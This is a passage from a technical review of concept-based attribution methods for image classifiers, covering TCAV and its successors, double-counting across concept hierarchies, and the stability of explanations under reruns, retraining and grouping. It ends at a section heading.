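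Here $X_k$ is the set of pictures of class $k$, and the gradient is taken with respect to the layer's activations. A score near 0.5 suggests no consistent relation, so Kim and colleagues use a t-test to check whether the average score over the retrained directions differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, they found that "striped" mattered for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. The test also rejected some directions for "dotted" that had scored high for zebras.

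"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checked TCAV's scores against a known answer by training networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them, and varying how often the captions were wrong. A network that relies on captions should do badly on pictures without them, and TCAV's scores agreed well with this check. Fifty people who were shown heatmaps instead of scores correctly identified the more important concept 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

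TCAV counts only the sign of each derivative. A concept with derivatives of 5, 5, 5 and −0.1 on four pictures scores 0.75, and so does one with 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −5. The sign can also be misleading. In *Cause and Effect*, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021) trained a network on pictures of dogs and cats whose captions always matched the animal. Yet the derivative of the "dog" score along the direction for the "cat" caption was positive for every test picture.

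### From a direction to a score for one picture

*Visual-TCAV* keeps the concept direction but scores individual pictures, and it takes account of the size of the effect. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers consist of channels, each with an activation at every position of a coarse grid. The method averages the direction over positions, which leaves one weight $q_i$ per channel. It then calculates:

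1. A concept map. At each position $p$, it adds up the channels' activations $F_i(p)$ using the concept's weights and discards negative totals: $M(p) = \max\bigl(0, \sum_i q_i F_i(p)\bigr)$. It rescales the result to between 0 and 1, using typical values from the concept pictures and the counterexamples. The map shows where the network detects the concept, whatever the class.
2. An attribution for each channel and position. It applies Integrated Gradients to the layer's activations, with zero as the baseline, and keeps only the positive values. It rescales them so that they sum to 1 for the class whose logit rises most above the baseline, and to proportionally less for the others.
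3. The concept's attribution. It multiplies each rescaled attribution $\hat g_i(p)$ by the channel's weight and the concept map, and adds up the results:

$$a = \sum_p \hat M(p) \sum_i \hat q_i\, \hat g_i(p)$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the channel's weight with negative values set to zero and the largest scaled to 1.

Suppose two channels have attributions of 0.4 and 0.2 at the husky's ears, and the remaining 0.4 lies on the snow. Suppose also that the concept "ear" has weights of 1 and 0.5 for these channels, and its concept map is 1 at the ears and 0 elsewhere. Its attribution is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. The result is relative to the strongest class and leaves out all evidence against the class.

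A network misclassified a picture of an ox as a dalmatian. The concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the "dalmatian" score, which a heatmap of the ox's body would not have shown.

The main validation experiment resembles Kim and colleagues' caption test. The researchers stamped a coloured letter on 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the training pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and trained a network on each version. They tested the networks on pictures with the wrong letter. As the share of stamped pictures rose, accuracy fell, and the attributions mostly moved from the objects to the letters. The zebras' "Z" was an exception, scoring nearly zero even in the network trained only on stamped pictures. This was correct because that network classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra. Plain TCAV scores stayed high for both objects and letters in most of these networks.

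A second test used the networks trained on 0 and 100 per cent stamped pictures. GPT-5, a language model that can read images, was used to judge from each explanation whether the object or the letter mattered more. Its answers were correct 98.33 per cent of the time with *Visual-TCAV*, 71.67 per cent with Grad-CAM and 65.83 per cent with Integrated Gradients. The comparison favours *Visual-TCAV* because its explanations include a number for each concept, while the others show a single heatmap.

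The researchers also removed each concept's component from the activations in steps and recorded the class logit at each step. For a ResNet-50 variant trained on ImageNet, the logit averaged 14.23 across the steps when they removed the concept with the highest attribution, 18.37 for the second and 18.87 for the third, so removing higher-ranked concepts lowered the logit more. In three of four networks, the attribution ranking matched the order of these effects for every class. The test uses the same direction as the attribution, so it can't show whether that direction represents "striped" or something that often accompanies stripes.

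### Matching neurons to a hierarchy of kinds

TCAV and its successor score one concept at a time. *HINT* starts from the full WordNet hierarchy above the ImageNet classes and identifies, in three steps, which neurons (here, channels) help to recognise each concept, from "canine" up to "animal" and "whole".

*HINT* first finds the regions of a layer that belong to a concept. For each picture, it calculates gradients at that layer, combines the channels into one value per position, scales these values to between 0 and 1, and keeps the positions at or above 0.5. According to a supplement to *HINT*, the gradient for a general concept still comes from the picture's specific class. The regions for "dog" in a husky photograph are therefore those that matter for "husky". In the earlier example with a husky, a malamute and a cat, these could include the eyes, which distinguished the breeds but gave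 no evidence for "dog".

Second, it trains a linear classifier to separate the concept's regions from those of other concepts and the background. Read literally, the printed formula includes the concept's own parents and children among the counterexamples, so a patch of husky fur would be both an example and a counterexample of "dog". A reimplementation should exclude parents and children from the counterexamples.

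Third, it estimates how much each neuron $d$ contributes to the concept classifier $L$:

$$\phi_d = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[L(S_i \cup \{d\}; r) - L(S_i; r)\bigr]\right|$$

$R$ contains all the regions, each $S_i$ is a random set of other neurons, and neurons outside the set receive random values. The formula would be a sampled Shapley value averaged over regions if it didn't take the absolute value. Because it does, the scores don't satisfy efficiency, although the supplement claims they do. If two neurons contribute +0.3 and −0.1 to the classifier's output for a region, the signed values sum to 0.2 and the absolute ones to 0.4. The scores can still be used to rank neurons, but they aren't shares of the output.

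These scores also differ from TCAV's because they measure how useful a neuron is for recognising "mammal", rather than how much "mammal" contributes to the network's score for "husky".

In the last convolutional block of a VGG-19 network, neuron 445 had the highest score for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and ranked among the top ten for "canine". Other neurons contributed to concepts in different branches of the hierarchy, as neuron 199 did for "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier responded to car wheels. General concepts became easier to recognise in later layers. The F1 score of the "mammal" classifier rose from 0.04 in an early layer to 0.46, 0.66 and finally about 0.8.

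The researchers conclude that networks embed the hierarchy in their neurons without seeing labels for the higher levels. The shared neurons are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because every mammal region is also an animal region. The mammal and animal classifiers therefore learn partly from the same examples and would tend to favour the same neurons under any nested grouping. A comparison with arbitrary groups of classes, such as half the mammals plus some furniture, would show how much of the overlap comes from WordNet's groups.

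### The localisation test

To check the associations, the researchers trained concept classifiers on only the highest-scoring neurons and used them to draw boxes around objects. They used an "animal" classifier on a set of bird photographs and a "whole" classifier on ImageNet. A box counted as correct if it overlapped the true box by more than 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes using 10 and 80 per cent of the neurons, alongside the best result from methods designed for localisation.

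| Network | Birds, 10% | Birds, 80% | Birds, best rival | ImageNet, 10% | ImageNet, 80% | ImageNet, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 66.6 | 64.8 | 69.3 | 64.7 | 62.6 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 60.2 | 80.2 | 73.7 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 54.5 |
| Inception v3 | 49.0 | 56.2 | 70.7 | 53.1 | 58.7 | 55.2 |

The existing methods had the advantage of fine-tuning on the bird photographs, which makes the ResNet-50 result impressive. But the description of the bird results as "comparable" to those methods doesn't fit Inception v3, which trails by more than 14 points. On ImageNet, Inception v3 beats the best existing method only with 80 per cent of its neurons.

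On VGG16, using a tenth of the neurons worked slightly better than using four fifths, so the scores pick out a small, useful set there. In a separate test with 20 neurons, Shapley-based selection also beat choosing neurons by the classifier's weights or at random. However, "whole" covers animals, people and plants, so finding it mostly means separating an object from its background. The test gives little evidence of whether the method distinguishes "canine" from "carnivore" correctly. The hierarchy also stops at the classifier's own classes, so it leaves out parts such as ears.

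### Decision trees over concepts

Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili question the assumption that a straight direction can represent a concept. To test for a concept at a given layer, they copy the network from that layer onwards and retrain the copy, starting from its existing weights, to recognise the concept. They argue that if a copy with the same structure can't learn to detect a concept, the original network can't be using it. A copy that does learn the concept doesn't prove that the original uses it, because the copy may learn to use information that the original ignores.

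They then run both classifiers on a set of unlabelled pictures and compare the predictions. Let $T$ be the class, such as "dog", and $C$ the concept, such as a caption. They test four relations:

- Necessary: pictures classified as $T$ always have $C$.
- Sufficient: pictures with $C$ are always classified as $T$.
- Negative necessary: pictures classified as $T$ never have $C$.
- Negative sufficient: pictures without $C$ are always classified as $T$.

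The score for "necessary" depends on how many pictures the network assigns to the class although they lack the concept. Suppose that, at a threshold of 0.5, 40 pictures have both the class and the concept, 50 have neither, and 2 have the class without the concept. The adapted precision is 40/42, the adapted recall is 50/52, and their harmonic mean is 0.96. The final score is the area under the curve of this mean over all thresholds. A score of 0.5 means no relation if the two probabilities are independent and evenly spread.

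In the experiment where TCAV's derivatives had the wrong sign, this method correctly gave "negative necessary" a score of 0.96. A non-linear classifier also helped in an earlier layer. It scored "negative necessary" at 0.78 and "negative sufficient" at 0.89, while a linear classifier gave all four relations similar scores.

The scores measure which predictions occur together in a sample. Despite the paper's title, they don't establish cause and effect, because the method doesn't involve changing the concept to see what happens. If all the wolves in the sample stand in snow, "snow" will score as necessary for "wolf" even in a classifier that ignores snow.

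To combine concepts, Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili train a decision tree to predict the network's output from the concept classifiers' outputs. They built one for the "zen garden" class of a scene classifier and another for a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4. The knee tree generally gave higher grades when signs of disease were present, as doctors would. A tree's faithfulness depends on how often it agrees with the network and how accurate the concept classifiers are, but the published accounts of these two trees don't include their rate of agreement.

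The levels of the paper's concept hierarchy record the order in which a tree tests for concepts, not which concepts are kinds or parts of others. Suppose a classifier predicts "wolf" if and only if it detects both fur and snow. A tree that tests for fur and then snow gives the same predictions as one that tests for snow and then fur. In the first tree, "snow" sits below "fur", although snow is neither a kind of fur nor a part of it. There is therefore no reason to add up the scores of the concepts below a node.

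The concept classifiers for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" responded most strongly to many of the same pictures. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili suggest that the scene network had merged the three into a general "animal" concept. But many of those pictures showed dirt fields, including a horse racing track, so "dirt field" might be a better name. Either way, scoring the three concepts separately would have been misleading, because the layer no longer distinguished them.

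### Counting the same evidence twice

*Visual-TCAV* warns against adding the scores of related concepts, and the earlier ear example shows why. The two channels' attributions at the ears sum to 0.6, of which "ear" received 0.5. If "fur" has channel weights of 0.5 and 1 there, it receives 0.4, so the two concepts' scores sum to 0.9, more than the total of 0.6. With overlapping image masks, we can count each pixel once, but there is no obvious rule for assigning a channel to a single concept.

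*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) traces much of this overlap to training concepts separately. Beards and mustaches often appear on the same faces, so the directions for "beard" and "mustache" align. Alignment is usually measured by the cosine, which for two unit vectors is their dot product. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Better-chosen pictures can reduce the overlap between "beard" and "mustache". But "husky" and "dog" should overlap, because every husky is a dog, and a husky direction with nothing in common with the dog direction would miss most of what makes a husky.

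Suppose the direction for "dog" is $d = (1, 0)$ and the direction for "husky" is $h = (0.8, 0.6)$, so their cosine is 0.8. A photograph has activations $(8, 3)$, and the network computes its "dogsled" score by giving them weights of 2 and 1, so the score is 2 × 8 + 1 × 3 = 19. A simple way to score a concept is to project the activations and the weights onto its direction, then multiply the two projections. This gives 8 × 2 = 16 for "dog" and 8.2 × 2.2 = 18.04 for "husky". The two concept scores sum to 34.04, nearly twice the "dogsled" score they are supposed to explain. If the directions were perpendicular, they would sum to 19.

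TCAV has the same problem. The derivative is 2 along "dog" and 2.2 along "husky", but 1.6 of the 2.2 comes from the component that "husky" shares with "dog".

### Three remedies

| Remedy | Dog | Husky | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the levels separately | 16 | 18.04 | none |
| Keep only what "husky" adds to "dog" | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| Fit both concepts jointly | 8 | 11 | 19 |

Reporting scores separately for each level doesn't change how they are calculated. Each score measures the evidence along one direction, and readers know not to add scores from different levels. But adding scores within a level can also count the same evidence twice, because siblings such as "husky" and "malamute" overlap too. Publishing the cosines between the concept directions with the scores would at least show how much the concepts share.

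The second remedy removes the parent's direction from the child's:

$$h - (h \cdot d)\,d = (0.8, 0.6) - 0.8 \times (1, 0) = (0, 0.6)$$

Rescaled to unit length, this is $(0, 1)$, and its score is 3 × 1 = 3. The result depends on the order. If "husky" comes first, its score stays at 18.04 and the score for "dog" is only 0.96. In a hierarchy, it makes sense to start with the parent, because the child's score then measures what the breed adds to the evidence for a dog. That score should be labelled "husky beyond dog", because the new direction may respond weakly to an ordinary husky and strongly to some other animal with the same markings. Sibling directions can still overlap after their shared parent's direction is removed, so the scores of several breeds may again fail to add up.

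Joint fitting finds the amounts of "dog" and "husky" that together reproduce the activations. Here, $(8, 3) = 4d + 5h$. Multiplying each amount by the projection of the weights onto that concept's direction gives scores of 4 × 2 = 8 for "dog" and 5 × 2.2 = 11 for "husky". Neither concept has priority, and the method extends to siblings and concepts with two parents. With more activations than concepts, the fit leaves a remainder, which needs its own line in the results.

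Joint fitting is unstable. If the cosine were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the same photograph would give "dog" about −26 and "husky" about +45. The scores would still sum to 19, but it would be absurd to conclude that dogs count heavily against "dogsled". Adding "malamute" to the list could also change both scores. Interpretable Basis Decomposition, an earlier method, picks concepts greedily instead of fitting them all at once, but Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili warn that greedy choices can be inaccurate and unstable too.

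Joint fitting works worst when concept directions have high cosine similarity, as those of parents and children tend to. It works better for a short list of concepts that overlap only a little, such as "striped", "snow" and "wheel". For a chain such as "animal", "dog" and "husky", removing the parent's direction at each step gives steadier scores that are easier to interpret.

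## How grouping changes stability

Fitting "dog" and "husky" jointly can turn a small change in their directions into a large change in both scores. Grouping pixels should have the opposite effect, because an average usually varies less than the individual scores. How much less depends on whether those scores vary together.

### Averaging correlated scores

Suppose a group contains $n$ pixel scores. Each score varies between runs with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two scores have correlation $r$. The variance of their sum consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r\sigma^2$ each. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the mean:

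$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\,r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) r\right]$$

Averaging 100 uncorrelated pixel scores reduces the standard deviation to 0.10 of its value for a single score. If each pair of scores has correlation $r = 0.3$, it falls only to about 0.55 of that value, and averaging 10,000 pixels instead of 100 barely lowers it further.

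The correlation $r$ between scores in a heatmap can vary widely with the attribution method. LIME gives every pixel in a super-pixel the same score, so $r = 1$ and averaging over those pixels does not reduce the variance. Shapley values estimated from sampled orders can be negatively correlated, because the scores from each order sum to exactly $v(N)$. When one feature's estimate rises, the total of the others must fall. If all $n$ features in the image have the same variance and the same pairwise correlation, that correlation is $-1/(n-1)$, and the mean over the whole image does not vary.

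Adding the scores instead of averaging them multiplies both the group score and its standard deviation by $n$, so the relative variation stays the same. This variation can still be large if positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Suppose a torso's fur scores 0.60 and its legs −0.58, each with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.03. The torso's total is then 0.02 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The total is negative in about a third of runs, although the fur practically always counts for the class and the legs against it.

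### Credit moving between redundant features

Retraining can change scores much more than resampling does. Suppose a classifier needs to see only one of a husky's ears. One training run produces a network in which the left ear scores 0.6 and the right ear 0.2, and the next run produces the reverse. A group containing both ears scores 0.8 each time. This is the case $n = 2$ and $r = -1$ in the variance formula, where the variance of the mean is zero.

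The ears are easy to group because they belong to the same part of the body, but features can also be redundant because they appear together in the training data. In the husky experiment, a network could learn to rely on either the wolf or the snow behind it. A part-whole hierarchy puts the animal and the snow in separate groups. If one run gives the snow 0.6 and the animal 0.2, and the next does the reverse, their scores remain unstable at every level below the whole photograph.

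That instability is worth keeping, because the two networks would treat a wolf on grass differently. Grouping the wolf and the snow as "winter scene" would give 0.8 for both networks and hide this difference. Grouping is most useful when it removes shifts between features that users regard as interchangeable, such as the two ears.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the problem of redundant features into a theorem about rankings. Their setting is tabular data, such as loan applications, whose features fall into groups. Features in the same group have a correlation $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and features in different groups are independent. Each random seed produces a model $f$, and $\varphi_j(f) \geq 0$ is the overall importance of feature $j$ in that model, for example its average absolute Shapley value across the data.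 They define three desirable properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$, the ranking places $j$ above $k$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking places one above the other. This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients.

The theorem needs one assumption, the Rashomon property. For any two features $j$ and $k$ in the same group, training can produce one model in which $j$ scores higher and another in which $k$ does. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

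The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking has to place one of the two features first, say $j$. A stable ranking then places $j$ first for every model. But in some model $k$ scores higher, so a faithful ranking would have to place $k$ first. The argument doesn't depend on errors in the scores, so computing Shapley values exactly would not help.

Caraker and colleagues also argue that the assumption is hard to avoid. If two features are interchangeable in the data and a randomised training procedure treats them alike, each should rank above the other in half of all runs. This requires that exact ties almost never happen, which they argue only informally.

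The solution is to give up completeness by allowing ties in the ranking. Caraker and colleagues train $M$ models with different seeds and average each feature's importance across them, which lowers the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/M$. If each feature in a group dominates equally often across the models, their averages are equal, so they tie.

In practice, the averages are rarely exactly equal. On synthetic data with ten features in groups of five, single models disagreed on which feature ranked higher in 16 to 19 per cent of the pairs within a group, while averages over 25 models disagreed in 3 to 4 per cent. Interchangeable pairs can't explain this improvement, because the difference between their averages is as likely to be positive as negative however many models we include, so two averages would still disagree half the time. The features in the test must have differed slightly,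 at least in the sampled data. Someone therefore has to decide when to call a pair tied, for example when the average difference is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

It is also unclear how much two features' true effects must differ before their ranking becomes stable. Caraker and colleagues varied this difference at a correlation of 0.9. With a difference of 0.2, 48 per cent of comparisons were reversed in one set of runs, but none were reversed in another set that apparently used the same correlation and difference.

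### From table columns to image concepts

The proof applies to any kind of data, but a ranking across many examples requires each feature to mean the same thing in every example. A table column called "income" does, but a pixel may show an ear in one photograph and snow in the next. Named concepts such as "ears", "eyes" and "snow" keep the same meaning across photographs, so the theorem applies more naturally to a ranking of concepts than to a ranking of pixels.

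If one concept contains all the interchangeable features, a ranking of concepts avoids the conflict as a tie does, by leaving the order of those features open. If the features are split between two concepts, as with the wolf and the snow, those concepts take the place of $j$ and $k$ in the theorem. Averaging over retrained networks would then give a stable result, but it would describe the training procedure, whereas a hospital or carmaker that has already installed a network needs to know what that particular network relies on.

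The coin-flip figure is less likely to carry over. Ears and eyes look different and help with different classes, so a network may consistently rely more on one of them across training runs. The theory for neural networks also applies only when training makes one feature in a group dominate, and it gives no general formula for by how much. There is a formula for gradient-boosted trees, but its predictions are rough. At a correlation of 0.9, it predicts that the dominant feature will appear in 5.3 times as many splits as the others, but measured ratios ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

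Explanations of single photographs are unlikely to be more stable than averages over many. Caraker and colleagues show that, if the effect of the seed is roughly independent of the example, the variance of the average importance is at most the average of the variances for individual examples. A concept whose rank keeps changing when importance is averaged over a test set will therefore tend to change rank in individual photographs too. The most direct check is to retrain the classifier several times and count how often two concepts swap ranks.

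### Separating scores across reruns

Retraining is expensive, but anyone can rerun an attribution method on a fixed classifier. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, do this 50 times per example and estimate a distribution for each feature's score. They measure how far apart two distributions $p$ and $q$ are with

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

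which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A method is $k$-stable on an example if $k$ is the largest number of top-ranked features for which every pair has a distance of at least some threshold, here 0.9.

If both distributions are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and their means differ by $\Delta$, the distance is

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z) - 1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

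where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations.

Combining this with the variance formula shows how much grouping can help. Suppose two concepts have mean pixel scores that differ by one standard deviation of a single pixel's score. For one pixel from each concept, $d$ is 0.55. For groups of 100 pixels, $d$ is practically 1 if the scores within a group are uncorrelated, but only 0.78 if their correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, $d$ would stay below the threshold of 0.9 however many pixels were grouped.

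Conti and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, a counterfactual method called DiCE and a method that assigns scores at random. They used 50 examples from each of four tabular datasets, on diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customer churn. For a random forest, SHAP's $k$ was at least as high as LIME's on all the diabetes and churn examples, 96 per cent of the phone examples and 74 per cent of the heart examples. On the diabetes and churn datasets, SHAP had enough samples to return almost the same scores every time. Image explanations have many more features, and taking enough samples to do this is usually impractical, so SHAP's advantage may not hold for images.

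They also checked whether a group of top features was separate from all the others, ignoring the order inside the group. For LIME on the churn data, the top six features were separate in about 60 per cent of examples, but the top four were separate in only about 30 per cent, presumably because the fourth and fifth features often had similar scores. A larger group isn't automatically more stable, and a concept hierarchy sets its group boundaries without using the scores.

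The distance can miss a stable ordering of image regions because it compares each feature's distribution separately. If noise raises and lowers the scores of "ears" and "eyes" together, their distributions can overlap heavily even though the ears come first in every run. Conti and colleagues assume that features are independent near the example, but adjacent regions of a photograph seldom are. Counting how often two concepts change places avoids this assumption.

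### Another meaning of "stable": the least core

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, call an explanation stable in a different sense, taken from game theory. They give each feature a score $x_i$ and write $x(S)$ for the total score of a set $S$. The scores must satisfy

$$x(N) = v(N), \qquad x(S) \geq v(S) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every set } S$$

with the smallest $\varepsilon \geq 0$ that makes this possible. The solutions form the least core. If the features were people sharing a profit, $\varepsilon$ would limit how much any subset could gain by leaving and working alone. The definition does not involve random seeds, noise or retraining.

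The least core can be very sensitive to grouping. The earlier classifier needs snow and at least one of two dog parts, a and b. Snow and a produce 1 without b, so they must receive all of it, and b gets nothing. By the same argument, a gets nothing, so snow gets everything. If we merge the two parts into "dog", neither dog nor snow produces anything alone, so any division of the 1 between them is allowed. The most even division gives each 1/2, which raises the dog's total from 0 to 1/2. With Shapley values, grouping raises it from 1/3 to 1/2.

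Nagarajan and colleagues recommend the least core for a different purpose, detecting what they call contextual distractors. A region $D$ is a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the image, $C$, lowers the class score. Since the attributions sum to $v(N)$ and $C$ must receive at least $v(C) - \varepsilon$, $D$ can receive at most $v(N) - v(C) + \varepsilon$, where $v(N) - v(C)$ is negative. Its Shapley value may still be high if it raises the class score when little else is visible.

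They produced such a distractor by putting a red marker on every dog picture and 30 per cent of the cat pictures in a training set of dogs, cats and birds. They then selected cat pictures in which the marker raised the "cat" score when little evidence for a cat was visible and lowered it when much of that evidence was visible. On a ResNet-50, patches covered by the marker had an average Shapley value of 0.220 and an average least-core score of 0.041. On a ViT-B/16, the averages were 0.419 and −0.221.

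They also looked for distractors in ImageNet photographs, starting from regions that people had judged not to be part of the main object. In a photograph of a stove, for example, adding the fire to a set of patches that already showed much of the stove lowered the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire had a Shapley value of 3.60 and a least-core score of 0.85. The table gives averages for these regions and, for each network, 200 randomly placed regions of similar size.

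| Regions | Network | Shapley value | Least core | Shapley value higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractors | ResNet-50 | 2.34 | 1.26 | 82.5% |
| Distractors | ViT-B/16 | 2.18 | 1.65 | 80.6% |
| Random | ResNet-50 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| Random | ViT-B/16 | 1.81 | 1.96 | 40.5% |

The opposite result for random regions suggests that Shapley values aren't simply higher everywhere. However, both sets went through several selection steps, and Nagarajan and colleagues caution that the sets also differ in other ways.

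Their comparison of $\varepsilon$ itself is weaker evidence. On 100 ImageNet pictures, the average was 0.58 for the least core, 0.69 for Shapley values and 0.70 for Grad-CAM. But the least core's scores are calculated to minimise $\varepsilon$, and its average comes from the same sampled sets of patches used for that minimisation. The other methods had no such advantage. The software also sampled only 4,096 of the roughly $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ sets in an image with 64 patches. The least core's scores could therefore vary between runs with a different sample or a different rule for choosing among several valid solutions.

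### Dates and logos on retinal images

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) examines image changes that should not matter. The study used 40 retinal photographs, ten from each of four public datasets, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. It used two systems. MedSAM finds the concepts by segmenting the image, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL answers a fixed prompt about them.

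The researchers cut each photograph into about seven super-pixels and blacked out 50 combinations of them. They fitted a model that predicts how the masking changes each concept's response, to identify the regions the concept depends on. To test stability, they added a date or the logo of Britain's National Health Service and compared the important regions before and after. Their measure, the Jaccard index, is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The table gives the range across the four datasets.

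| Concept | MedSAM, date | MedSAM, logo | Qwen, date | Qwen, logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optic disc | 0.96–0.98 | 0.45–0.99 | 0.43–0.67 | 0.43–0.67 |
| Blood vessels | 0.66–0.72 | 0.25–0.43 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.43–1.00 |
| Lesions | 0.43–0.60 | 0.25–0.51 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.67–1.00 |

Neither system was more stable overall. MedSAM was most stable on the optic disc, where Qwen was least stable, and Qwen was most stable on lesions. The index is coarse because it compares short lists. Replacing one region in a list of five lowers it from 1 to 0.67. Many of the individual results are 0.25, 0.43 or 0.67, which is what two lists of five regions would give if they shared two, three or four.

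Mollapour and colleagues also reran the analysis on unchanged photographs, and the standard deviation of a concept's importance never exceeded 0.019. MedSAM's lesion scores on the APTOS dataset hardly varied between reruns, yet adding a date to those photographs reduced the overlap to 0.50. Stability across reruns is therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation will change when a date or logo is added.

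High stability can be misleading, because an explanation can stay the same when the model makes little use of the evidence. Qwen's lesion explanations, for example, overlapped nearly perfectly with and without an added date. But when the researchers masked regions relevant to lesions, the size of the change in Qwen's answer correlated only weakly to moderately with the amount masked (0.18 to 0.45), and none of the four correlations was statistically significant.

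These experiments test how systems detect concepts, not how much a detected concept contributes to a classifier's decision. If a diagnostic network used these concept scores, any instability in that network would add to the instability in concept detection.

### Instability from masks and labels

Mollapour and colleagues kept the target of seven super-pixels throughout, so their results don't show the effect of a different segmentation. But grouping depends on masks, which introduce errors that a plain heatmap doesn't have.

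Small concepts are most at risk from a one-pixel error in their outline, because a larger share of their pixels lies on the edge. If the husky's ears formed a square of 10 by 10 pixels, 36 per cent of those pixels would lie on its edge, compared with 13 per cent for a torso of 30 by 30 pixels. Such errors matter more where attribution is concentrated along edges, as it seemed to be along the skyline in Theiner and colleagues' photographs.

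Moving up the hierarchy reduces the effect of some segmentation errors. If a segmenter assigns a few ear pixels to the eyes, the attribution sums for both parts change, but the sum for the head doesn't. However, an error at the outline of the whole dog affects every level up to "dog".

When the method treats regions as units and recalculates their scores, a boundary between two parts can affect the rest of the picture as well, as when merging the husky's ears and eyes raised the torso's Shapley value from 1 to 1.5. The total variance of a concept's score $s$ over random seeds and segmentations $g$ is

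$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathbb{E}_g\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid g)\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}_g\bigl(\mathbb{E}[s \mid g]\bigr)$$

More model evaluations shrink the first term, which comes from sampling, but not the second, which comes from the segmentation. If the software merges the ears and eyes half the time, the second term for the torso is 0.0625, a standard deviation of 0.25. With a sampling error of 0.05, the overall standard deviation is 0.255, so perfect sampling would only reduce it to 0.25. O-Shap's T-property doesn't prevent this variation, because it concerns the class assigned to nested regions and not the size of their scores.

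Two segmenters can draw the same outlines but label them differently. One may call the thick fur around a husky's neck "head" and another "torso", which moves the fur's whole score to a different branch. Safaei and colleagues' check using the simulator's true labels is one of the few measurements of how much labelling errors matter.

A proper test would keep the photograph, classifier and heatmap fixed, run several segmenters, or one segmenter with several settings, and record how much each named concept's score changes. Rerunning the attribution method with the segmentation fixed would give the other term of the formula. With both results, users could decide whether to work on getting more samples or better masks.

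### Random groupings as a control

If a concept hierarchy gives more stable scores than single pixels, that alone is weak evidence that its concepts are well chosen, because averaging reduces the variance of almost any large group. In the extreme case, a hierarchy cut at its root has the whole image as its only group. That group receives 100 per cent of the total score for every seed, segmentation and retrained network, but the score cannot separate the contribution of ears from that of snow. Conti and colleagues similarly note that a method returning arbitrary but fixed and distinct scores would achieve the highest possible $k$-stability.

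The researcher should therefore compare the hierarchy's stability with that of random groupings that have the same number and sizes of groups. For the husky photograph, this means dividing the 4,020 pixels at random into groups of 3,000, 900, 100 and 20. The researcher keeps each random grouping fixed, uses it to pool the scores from the same set of reruns, and measures how much the group scores vary. A few hundred random groupings are enough to show whether the named concepts are unusually stable. This needs no further model evaluations if the group scores are pooled pixel scores, but Owen values have to be recalculated for each grouping.

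Group size alone can make results very stable. The four husky regions have a total score of 0.87, so random groups of these sizes would have average sums of about 0.65, 0.19, 0.02 and 0.004. Ranking them by sum would give nearly the same order in every run because larger groups have larger sums on average. Large groups also hide shifts in credit between redundant features. Two given pixels land in the same random group 61 per cent of the time, usually the group of 3,000, and credit that moves between them then doesn't change the group's sum.

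A group of randomly scattered pixels can also look more stable than a real concept, because scattered pixels tend to be less correlated than neighbouring ones. If the correlation is 0.3 between pixels within an ear but 0.02 between scattered pixels, the mean of 100 ear pixels has a standard deviation of 0.55 times the single-pixel value, while the mean of 100 scattered pixels has 0.17. A fairer control uses connected regions of the same sizes in random positions. For a hierarchy with several levels, the random regions should also nest in the same way. For a taxonomy of classes, the researcher can shuffle the classes among superclasses while keeping each superclass the same size.

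Variation also has to be compared with the differences between groups. Large, scattered random groups all have means close to the image's average, so their scores may barely change between runs while their order changes often. Dividing the gap between two groups' scores by the standard deviation of that gap across runs accounts for both. If the head and torso differ by 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ratio is 3. Two random groups that differ by 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02 have a ratio of only 1, although their gap varies less.

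Nagarajan and colleagues' randomly placed regions are a partial precedent, since they match the distractors in size and form connected segments. But the regions come from different photographs, and the experiment compares two attribution methods on single regions rather than a complete named grouping with random groupings of the same picture.

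## How grouping changes faithfulness

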